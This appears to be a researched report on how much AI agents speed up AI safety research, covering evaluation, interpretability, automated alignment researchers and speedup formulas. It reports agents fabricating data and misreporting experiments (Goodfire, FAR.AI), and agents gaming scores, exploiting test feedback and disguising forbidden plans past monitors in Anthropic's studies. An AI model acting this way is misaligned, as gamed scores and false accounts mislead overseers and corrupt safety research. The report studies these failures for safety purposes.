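Government evaluators describe a similar problem. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models to search its evaluation transcripts for signs that models had cheated, because there were too many to read by hand. It would not have done the full search without AI, so there is no earlier search time to compare with.

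AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) gives more detail about where people's time went. For two weeks, AISI's engineers used several models to look for security flaws in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They asked a coding agent for a security review of the source code, built an automated test in which an agent tried to reach data it should not have been able to see, and had a security researcher work interactively with an agent and approve each of its actions.

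The source-code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it took the most human time. Many of the flaws were less serious than the model's reports indicated, or impossible to exploit, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort them. The other two methods took longer to set up but gave clearer results. Both found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, which AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees.

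AISI did not estimate how long its engineers would have needed without AI, and the task was security work rather than model evaluation. But the exercise shows why a short set-up time can be misleading. If a tool produces a hundred claims in an hour and an expert needs twenty minutes to check each one, the job takes more than four working days.

### An interpretability estimate and its revision

The most specific estimate from interpretability comes from Dan Braun, who has published several papers on parameter decomposition. This method tries to split a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training that its behaviour depends on, into simpler parts that each do something a person can understand. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, published on 29 June 2025, Braun wrote that AI might have given his research a speedup of 1.5x to 2x over the previous month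 or two. He expected 3x to 5x compared with a year earlier after another six to twelve months of work on tools, even without better models.

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, he reasons from how his team spent its time. The team tested each version of its method on toy models, tiny networks built for study. It trained the model many times with different settings, used the measurements and charts to find what had gone wrong, then changed the settings or the training method and repeated the process. The team had more than 20 possible changes to the training method to test, and it could not try every combination at once because very wide searches took too long to run and produced too much for people to read.

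Braun thought that many agents could each run a few rounds of this cycle, and that people would then review the best results and choose the next direction. He expected most of the gain to come from repeated rounds of testing, since these usually relied on clear measurements and needed little thought. He didn't expect the models of the time to design good changes to the training method, although he thought one of their suggestions might give a researcher an idea. He also expected agents to go off track after a few rounds.

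Two months later, he wrote that he had generalised too much from the previous six to twelve months of work. After his team moved from toy models to real ones, training jobs that had taken less than an hour took more than three, and the researchers spent more time thinking about which variants made sense. He cut his estimate to 1.5x to 2x for the work on real models but still stood by 3x to 5x for the toy-model work.

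An example shows how moving from toy models to real ones could reduce the speedup. Suppose a round of toy-model work takes two hours of a researcher's time and 45 minutes of training, and agents cut the researcher's time to 30 minutes. The round shrinks from 2.75 hours to 1.25, a speedup of 2.2x. With a real model that trains for three hours, the same saving shortens the round from five hours to 3.5, a speedup of about 1.4x. If the real model's results are harder to read and agents can only halve the researcher's time, the speedup is 1.25x. The researcher could do other work during training but would still have to wait for the result before choosing the next test.

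Braun's figures are his own judgement of one project with mid-2025 tools, and he reports no timings. He also thought that most safety research was less conceptual than his own and would therefore gain more. That doesn't follow if the less conceptual projects also use large models that train slowly. The reader who doubted that menial work would be easy to automate had already shortened the cycle of running and checking experiments, and would have spent any spare time improving infrastructure and search methods instead of handing work to agents.

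### Agents that run interpretability experiments

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, tried something close to what Braun had proposed. *You and Your Research Agent* describes the company's several months of work with an experimental agent called Scribe. In one test, researchers gave Scribe a model trained on DNA and asked it to find interesting features, patterns inside the model that correspond to something recognisable. Scribe found a feature that responds to a particular kind of RNA gene, but people at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported that feature in a paper. In another test, it located the neurons that let the language model GPT-2 recite the digits of pi.

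The rediscovered feature is a partial check on the agent's work, since researchers had found the same result independently. But Goodfire doesn't report how long any of its examples took, with or without the agent. It also chose the examples to show what agents can do, so they can't be used to estimate how often Scribe failed.

Goodfire's most useful finding for speed was that agents should work in notebooks, which let them run a program one piece at a time. An agent that writes ordinary scripts may spend several minutes loading a large model, hit a trivial error and have to start again. In a notebook, the model stays loaded, so the agent can fix the error and rerun only that step. This helps most when experiments are short and need many small corrections.

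Checking results was much harder than running experiments, because few experiments come with tests. Goodfire found that agents tended to be optimistic. When a bug stopped them from getting real data, they sometimes made up data. They described weak results as meaningful, and they accepted 100% accuracies that came from their own mistakes. Goodfire had some success using a second model to review the first one's work, but said the time people need for checking is increasingly the bottleneck.

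*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, also describes agents that reported switching off parts of a model to test their function when their code had not done so. The speaker argued that automation won't advance interpretability until people can also automate some of the checking, and that nobody yet has the tools to judge the agents that would do the checking.

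Goodfire did find that using agents for research has some advantages over using them for software development. Several agents can try the same open question in different ways, and agreement between them is some evidence that the answer is right. Unread results also do less harm than unread code, because a researcher can continue with related questions before understanding the results. But an experiment that nobody has checked adds little to what the team knows, so counting experiments would exaggerate the gain.

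### Which tasks gain most, and how good is the evidence?

| Work | Reported gain | Compared with | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding by seven METR staff | Central estimates of 2.1x to 11.6x, a soft upper bound | An AI judge's estimate of the time by hand | None reported |
| Braun's work on toy models | 1.5x to 2x at the time, 3x to 5x with better tools | His judgement of the pace a year earlier | None reported |
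| Braun's work on real models | 1.5x to 2x with better tools | His judgement of the pace a year earlier | None reported |
| Testing a hypothesis with Petri | Minutes of hands-on effort | No figure | AISI used the tool but reported no timings |
| Four evaluations built with Bloom | A few days in total | No figure | None reported |
| AISI's search for security flaws | No figure | No figure | None reported |
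| Goodfire's experiments | No figure | No figure | One result matched a published finding |

Only METR's figures come from records of work, and they cover seven people in a single month. Other organisations that could produce similar figures don't appear to have done so. AISI published a pilot study of AI and productivity in February 2026, but it covered common workplace tasks. As of October 2026, the blog of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, listed no posts about time saved in its own work. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the newcomers he supervises already work much faster with AI, but this is second-hand and comes with no figure.

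The accounts are more consistent about which tasks AI speeds up than about how much. The largest gains seem to come from tasks with clear goals, short attempts and easily spotted mistakes, such as trying many settings on a toy model, writing variations on a test scenario and building internal tools. Gains may be even larger for reading large numbers of transcripts when a team only needs to find the few worth a closer look, although nobody would have read some of those transcripts by hand.

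Gains are smaller for experiments on large models, where training time limits each round, and for results that an expert has to verify. They seem smallest when researchers choose what to study. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing test strategies but good at varying one a person had written. Braun expected agents to run his experiments but not to design the next version of his method. Goodfire reported that agents proposed surprisingly good follow-up experiments, but those too started from a result the agent already had. An evaluation engineer who mostly builds scenarios could therefore gain several times as much as an interpretability researcher trying to interpret an ambiguous result. These observations date from 2025, and newer models may be better at choosing a direction.

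## How much alignment research can AI agents do with little human help?

Researchers using the tools described so far still chose each new experiment themselves. In 2026, several groups tested agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments, read the results and decided what to try next. Anthropic calls such agents "automated alignment researchers". In two Anthropic studies, these agents outscored human researchers on problems where the success of each attempt could be measured with a number. A group led from Princeton University gave agents open questions with no such measure, and expert graders rejected both resulting papers.

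### A first test with a single score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents worked on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do nearly as well as it would have with correct labels. The score is the share of that gap a method recovers:

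performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

Two team members spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research to set a human baseline. Their best score was 0.23 on a task that involved judging which of two chat responses is better. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. Each agent had the code for the human-tuned methods from the start, could run any experiments it chose, and could share findings on a forum.

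If both researchers worked eight-hour days, the baseline took 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, that comes to about $16,800, nearly as much as the agents cost. The agents got a far better result, but the researchers were tuning known methods rather than inventing new ones, and they had a seventh of the hours. The comparison doesn't show what they could have done with as many hours as the agents had.

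People also shaped the agents' search by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and the agents did much better with these. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that without them the agents quickly settled on similar ideas but still reached almost triple the human score. Giving the agents a fixed workflow made their results worse.

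The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, one ignored the weak teacher and chose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that scored best by chance. One agent worked out the correct labels by changing its answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and the team used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game.

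The winning methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's production training system to try, on Claude Sonnet 4, a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. One trial of one method is weak evidence that the others would fail too, and the team suspects it did not get the best performance out of the model. But it concluded that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

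### Ten failures and stricter rules

Wen and colleagues recommended letting agents search on several datasets and then testing the results on new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did both in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, one at a time, by further training a small open model. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and a hidden benchmark then tested whether the improvement carried over.

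| Failure | What the model does | What was new in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Another dataset, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by a trick | An unseen type of trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | A setting where the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Unseen games |
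| Deception | Says something it knows to be false under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes and other occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | An unseen regulation |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a proxy for the goal instead of what the user wants | Choices in a text adventure |
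| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five separate researcher agents then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their instructions included the benchmark names and the model's starting scores, but no test questions. The agents could search the web and read each other's results and code. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

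The rules were meant to prevent shortcuts. Agents could not train on benchmark data, on answers they had written themselves, or on data from any larger model. A separate copy of Claude read the code for each method and blocked those that broke the rules. The agents then submitted a trained model, not a set of answers, to an evaluator whose test data they could not open.

Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark by the "safety headroom" a method closed, which is the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score of 1:

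headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half its headroom. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks for a given failure. If a method closes 50% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 4% on a third, its overall score is about 22%, whereas an ordinary average would give 35%. If it leaves any benchmark no better than before, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore gains little by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

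Methods also had to pass a check on general knowledge, maths and instruction-following. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

### How well the fixes held up

The agents improved their scores on all ten failures, and their top-ranked method for each also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied one leading method per failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it still reduced the failure. In tests with Petri, the automated auditing tool, the agents' methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

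In an earlier version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the winning method cut prompt injection from 8.7 to 2.1 and deception from 7.5 to 5.7 on Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The agents had not optimised for Petri in these runs, so the gains are good evidence that the methods changed behaviour and did not merely fit the benchmarks. But the fixes were partial, and the best sycophancy method closed only 26.4% of the headroom. On deception, a mid-ranked method did as well in the audit as the winner, so much of the search may have added little.

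The results depended heavily on the benchmarks people had chosen. One team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom. On two prompt-injection benchmarks not used to develop it, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made results on the second one worse.

The checks on side effects mattered just as much. In two further runs, 12 agents spent a week improving a larger model on ten kinds of harm at once. On the smaller of the two models, which had 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 on a combined score, but the model had learned to refuse too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed the check for this reached 21.6. People had set up that check beforehand, and without it the agents would have delivered a less helpful model as their best result.

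The check on general ability in the main runs was looser. Instruction-following got worse in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every drop passed because the tests were too small to detect losses of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may also harm abilities they didn't measure.

Claude models monitoring the agents found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the monitors may have missed some cases.

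In an experiment closer to Anthropic's own work, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours trying to raise the score on that audit, which tests only part of what Anthropic's alignment training covers. The result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of that training.

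### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method under the same rules as the agents. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues turned each idea into code, trained the model with three random seeds and scored it.

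The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts would score well by chance, which inflates the best score. A researcher whose method damaged instruction-following would normally adjust the training and try again, as the agents did. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories might produce stronger ideas, because they have more resources, time and motivation.

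On deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. They differed mainly in refinements, so the agents may have won as much through the chance to tune their method repeatedly as through a better idea.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea as a starting point, and 30 of these runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early attempts more varied, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final score was no better. Wen and colleagues did see a gain from varied starting points, but they supplied vague directions, while Chen and colleagues supplied complete methods and a literature survey.

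That survey also limits what the result shows about the value of human ideas, because both groups of agents drew on years of published human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, building on a published paper. The experiment suggests that the agents didn't need another idea from an experienced researcher on problems researchers had already studied closely.

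Other groups have seen agents beat experts on tasks with a fixed scoring method. For example, agents in an experiment by the company Prime Intellect made a small language model train faster. Such results support the general finding but don't repeat Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic has released the code for both of its studies, so outsiders can try to repeat them.

### Research questions without a score

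*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a different kind of problem. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, from a team that included AISI researchers, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the tables of data given to a model differ from what it was built to handle. The agents could not find the answers online, and the original researchers could judge in detail whether the agents had made progress.

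For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, GPUs and web access to write a paper worthy of a top conference. One of the original researchers then rated each paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personas paper received a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft.

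The agents' research judgement was much weaker. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those the original researchers had first tried, but dropped them after small tests. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after five hours, once the first method had produced some basic positive results. The other agent abandoned its six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. The paper's reviewer compared this to proving a general claim from a few examples.

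The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

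Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their set-up had caused the earlier failure. This agent used better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It, too, failed to make a new contribution.

The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. Some of the study's designers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the scores were so low that bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections. The agents also had days for work that had taken the original researchers months, although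 the agents stopped well short of using all their resources.

These agents ran on the same model as Anthropic's main agents in August, so the model's ability can't explain the different outcomes. The software and the number of agents differed, but the clearest difference was the feedback. On the scored tasks, an agent learned after each attempt whether it had done better or worse than the last, and could build on the best-scoring of 150 methods. On the open questions, reviewers kept rejecting the draft, and the agent had to decide for itself whether to repair or abandon it.

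Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, 2026), which argues that AI-run alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The two rejected papers were a milder case, because the experts could see what was wrong with them.

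### How much human time did the agents save?

None of the three studies reports the total time people spent, so none yields a speedup factor. Their published figures cover only part of the work.

| Study | Human work to compare with | Agents' work | Human time not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Two researchers for seven days | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | Building the tests, patching loopholes, checking methods |
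| Chen and colleagues | 30 ideas at up to eight hours each | Up to 240 agent-hours per failure, about $4 an hour in model fees | Choosing benchmarks, writing rules, turning human ideas into code, checking results |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Months of work on each original paper | Six days per question, with less than half of $3,000 in model credits | Preparing the agents, supervising the runs, reviewing the papers |

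The two cost figures from Anthropic can't be compared directly because they cover different expenses. Wen and colleagues' figure, about $22 per agent-hour, includes the cost of training models. The $4 figure covers only model fees, and each of the week-long runs on larger models could also use up to about 16,000 GPU-hours.

People and agents also didn't do the same work, so their times can't be compared directly. The two researchers in the first study reached 0.23, and nobody knows whether they would have reached 0.97 or how long it would have taken. In the second study, the 28 researchers wrote proposals and ran no experiments.

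Counting the agents' attempts as human work would be misleading. If each of the 1,601 methods had taken a person eight hours to devise, they would add up to more than six years of full-time work. But no team would have tried 1,601 methods by hand, and most were minor variations that did worse than the best one. The same problem arises with work that people do only because AI made it easy.

The agents did the middle part of the research, while people still chose which failures mattered, found ways to measure them and decided which side effects would rule out a method. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. With four to six safety benchmarks per failure, that comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items across all the failures. At two minutes each, reading them would take roughly 70 to 100 hours, not counting the benchmarks they rejected.

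An example with invented hours shows how this limits the gain. Suppose a project to reduce one failure takes a researcher 40 hours to build the tests, 80 hours to devise and try training methods, and 20 hours to check the best one. If agents do all the work of devising and trying methods, the researcher's time falls from 140 hours to 60, a speedup of 2.3x. If supervising the agents and closing loopholes takes the researcher another 20 hours, the speedup is 1.75x. Having the agents try ten times as many methods would not change either figure.

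Reusing the tests would help. If the researcher studied the same failure again in a later model, the work would take 100 hours by hand. With agents it would take 20 hours, or 40 with supervision, a speedup of 5x or 2.5x. Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks need adjusting for each model as the tasks become too easy, which would reduce this advantage.

Checking the winning methods may not take long yet. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, but they don't report the hours. They expect checking to become harder if agents optimise only for a score and arrive at methods that people can't follow.

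Agents may still save researchers time on open questions, even though these papers were rejected. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what agents could do alone, so they gave no advice specific to the research. A researcher working with the personas agent could have told it after five hours to keep exploring, and might still have saved a great deal of time on the literature survey, the computing set-up and the hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers praised the literature surveys and found minor results that interested them. But neither got an answer to the question, and Kirgis and colleagues say that reviews this thorough take an expert days.

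## Do faster researchers mean faster progress on safety?

Even if AI makes each safety researcher twice as productive, the field may not progress twice as fast. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, good research questions and people who can tell whether an answer is right, and AI doesn't help equally with all of these. Nobody has measured how much faster safety research is moving. The closest estimates are for AI research in general, and safety research differs in ways that could make its speedup larger or smaller.

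### From engineering to overall progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the effect of AI tools in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). His best guess was that at the start of April 2026 they sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. He counted planning, software design and meetings with other engineers as engineering, along with writing code. But he put the speedup in overall AI progress at only 1.15x to 1.2x.

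A speedup in engineering produces a smaller speedup in AI progress. Engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, and developing better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

Greenblatt's 1.6x is a serial uplift for engineering that already accounts for task substitution. Without that adjustment, he thinks the figure might be 3x to 20x. His estimate also accounts for AI-written code being sloppier and less well understood. He thinks much of AI research can tolerate this, because its experiments tend to be small and self-contained. Safety research may tolerate it less, because a bug in a test for deception could make a dangerous model look safe, while a bug in a new training method will often show up as a worse model.

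These are one informed person's guesses, and he gave no supporting argument for most of them. He made them before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In a later essay, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x for all research labour, with low confidence in both.

### How much computing power limits the gain

The same essay contains a rough formula for the step from labour to research, which Kwa also uses:

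speedup in AI research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that doubling both researchers' speed and the computing power for experiments would double the pace of progress. If computing power stays the same, the second term equals 1, and Kwa's simplest estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, 2.83x, speeds up research by 1.77x. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.52x, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90% of coding.

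Greenblatt then accounts for the fact that training runs would have grown anyway. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to more computing power for training. If researcher uplift is 4x, research speeds up by about 2.14x and overall progress by 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75x. His own guess of 1.55x for researcher uplift gives 1.27x for research and 1.18x for overall progress, which is within his April range.

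The exponents are guesses too. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing power, or the reverse. An uplift of 2.83x would then speed up research by between 1.37x and 2.07x. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to estimate from relative prices how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, but its findings were inconclusive. They suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

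Later figures from Anthropic give some idea of which exponents are realistic. In September, the company estimated that AI had sped up its progress by at least 1.5x. Under Greenblatt's main formula, that implies a researcher uplift of about 2.8x, close to Kwa's simplest estimate. But METR's assessment that autumn implies a speedup of about 1.7x, which would require an uplift of about 3.7x, or only 2.8x if the labour exponent is 0.7. Either Anthropic's researchers gained more than Kwa estimated, or their gains sped up the company's overall progress more than Greenblatt assumed, or METR's figure is too high.

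Computing power is also growing, tripling every year according to Kwa. That growth alone would multiply the effective input to AI research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52x, AI research would go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI tools would account for only a factor of two.

### Why safety research may keep more of the gain

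Many safety projects need little computing power. Theorists need hardly any, and evaluation teams often test models that someone else has already trained. If experiments rarely hold up the work, more of the researchers' speedup should turn into faster progress for the field. Nobody has estimated the exponent for safety research, but with an illustrative value of 0.8, an uplift of 2.83x would speed up research by 2.3x instead of 1.77x.

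| Researcher uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.14x | 1.27x | 1.36x | 1.42x |
| 2x | 1.23x | 1.46x | 1.62x | 1.74x |
| 2.83x | 1.37x | 1.77x | 2.07x | 2.30x |
| 4x | 1.52x | 2.14x | 2.64x | 3.03x |

The right exponent surely varies within the field. It may be close to 1 for theory, but lower for a team like Braun's, whose experiments slowed down when it moved from toy models to real ones. Coding agents also use computing power. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A small safety organisation that can't afford to run many agents will get less uplift from them.

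Because safety research depends less on computing power, it also gains less when computing power becomes plentiful. With an exponent of 0.2 for computing power, tripling it every year raises the effective input to safety research by only about 1.25x a year. In Kwa's two-year example, safety research would go about 4.1 times as fast, even if its computing power also grew eightfold. It would gain a factor of 2.7 from its researchers, compared with 2 for capabilities research (work to make models more able), but capabilities research would still speed up more overall.

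### Comparing safety with capabilities research

The formula treats all labour alike, but AI helps most when it can tell whether an attempt has worked. Chan and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

To quantify this concern, a contributor to an online forum spent about a week estimating the order in which different areas of AI research would reach a tenfold speedup from AI. He chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI should speed up more easily. He skimmed papers and AI-written reports on the daily work in each area. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for scores and averaged them with his own, giving his own more weight. He then weighted the factors by how important he judged them.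 The table averages his scores for the five areas on each side.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Work is routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Papers and code are available to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Success is easy to check | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Labour limits progress more than computing power does | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
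| AI systems are unlikely to sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Companies have a reason to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Among the safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 5.93. AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers, came next at 5.78, followed by interpretability at 5.53. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, scored 4.76, and alignment theory was last at 4.04. Among the capabilities areas, building the software that lets a model act as an agent scored highest, at 7.35. Better algorithms for pre-training, the first large stage of training a model, scored 5.37, below three of the safety areas, because it needs so much computing power.

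These scores don't measure speedups, so an area that scores 6 won't necessarily speed up twice as much as one that scores 3. The ranking also depends heavily on how easy success is to check. Without that factor, the gap between the two averages shrinks from 1.24 points to less than 0.1. Computing power favours safety by almost as much as ease of checking favours capabilities, and the two factors together make up well over half of the total weight.

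The contributor acknowledged these weaknesses. He was unsure of both the scores and the weights. His model leaves out how easily people can divide the work among many agents, where people remain a bottleneck, the effects of partial automation, and researchers moving between areas. He also noted that better AI might speed up all the areas at nearly the same time, which would make their order matter less. In a pilot interview with a researcher, he found that concrete questions worked better than asking for scores from 1 to 10, although his own analysis relies on such scores.

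### Short tasks and rough work

One reader thought he had underestimated how much task length would favour safety research as AI improved. Once an AI system can do most tasks that take a week, each test of whether a new version is better may also take a week or more. Capabilities researchers will then have to speed up their tests or find a quicker proxy, but many areas of alignment research can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The reader made exceptions for making models cheaper to run, which doesn't require measuring new abilities, and for pre-training, where how well a model predicts text is already a good proxy.

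Another reader asked whether safety research involves shorter tasks or whether its researchers just have more easy questions left to answer. The first reader replied that the shorter tasks were mostly due to the nature of the work. The most direct test of whether a model is only pretending to be aligned would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. Nobody can run that test, so safety researchers have always relied on substitutes, many of which are quick. The first reader also conceded that the point was more about how easily researchers can check success than about task length. If so, the point weakens the factor that did most to put capabilities ahead.

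A separate objection was that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. For example, a hundred examples of an AI system trying to plant a back door in code are useful for control research even if they would fool only amateurs, while a hundred mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are probably worth little. The contributor liked this idea and thought that large amounts of mediocre work would also help with tests for dangerous capabilities. He thought the objection overlapped slightly with ease of checking, since many poor attempts do little harm if people can easily pick out the good ones, but that it also mattered for other reasons. He left it out of his model and said it did not affect his conclusions.

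The experiments of 2026 suggest that researchers can partly control how easy their work is to check. In Anthropic's tests, choosing benchmarks and writing rules against cheating made part of safety research as easy to score as much of capabilities research.

### Choosing the right question

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), alignment researcher David Africa argues that the main limit on alignment research is now turning vague worries into precise questions and judging which of them matter, rather than carrying out experiments. He divides the work into four kinds.

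| Kind of work | Example | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for one capability | Continuing gains, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
| Making a vague worry precise | Defining deception well enough to test for it | A gain of about 2x, with no leap within 18 months |
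| Judging research directions | Deciding whether an approach is worth pursuing | Help at the margins, and the last kind of work to be automated |

In the third kind of work, a researcher might ask an AI system for twenty ways to define a "persona" inside a language model, such as a cluster of similar internal states or a pattern that the model tends to return to. AI can produce the list quickly, but Africa thinks a person still has to decide which definition captures the worry that started the project. He says three of the five research programmes he looked at had not yet found the right precise questions.

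He also cites work at Google DeepMind on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can tell who is right. That work advanced slowly despite a strong team and access to automation. Problems such as jurors whose judgements were too similar were hard to foresee, and the team needed datasets to measure improvement.

The parts of a project that AI speeds up least limit the overall speedup. In a hypothetical project, framing the question takes 40% of the time and experiments take 60%. If AI makes the framing 2x as fast and the experiments 10x as fast, the project takes 26% as long, a speedup of 3.8x. Doubling the speed of the experiments again raises this only to about 4.3x. If AI doesn't help with the framing, the project can never go more than 2.5 times as fast, however quickly agents run the experiments.

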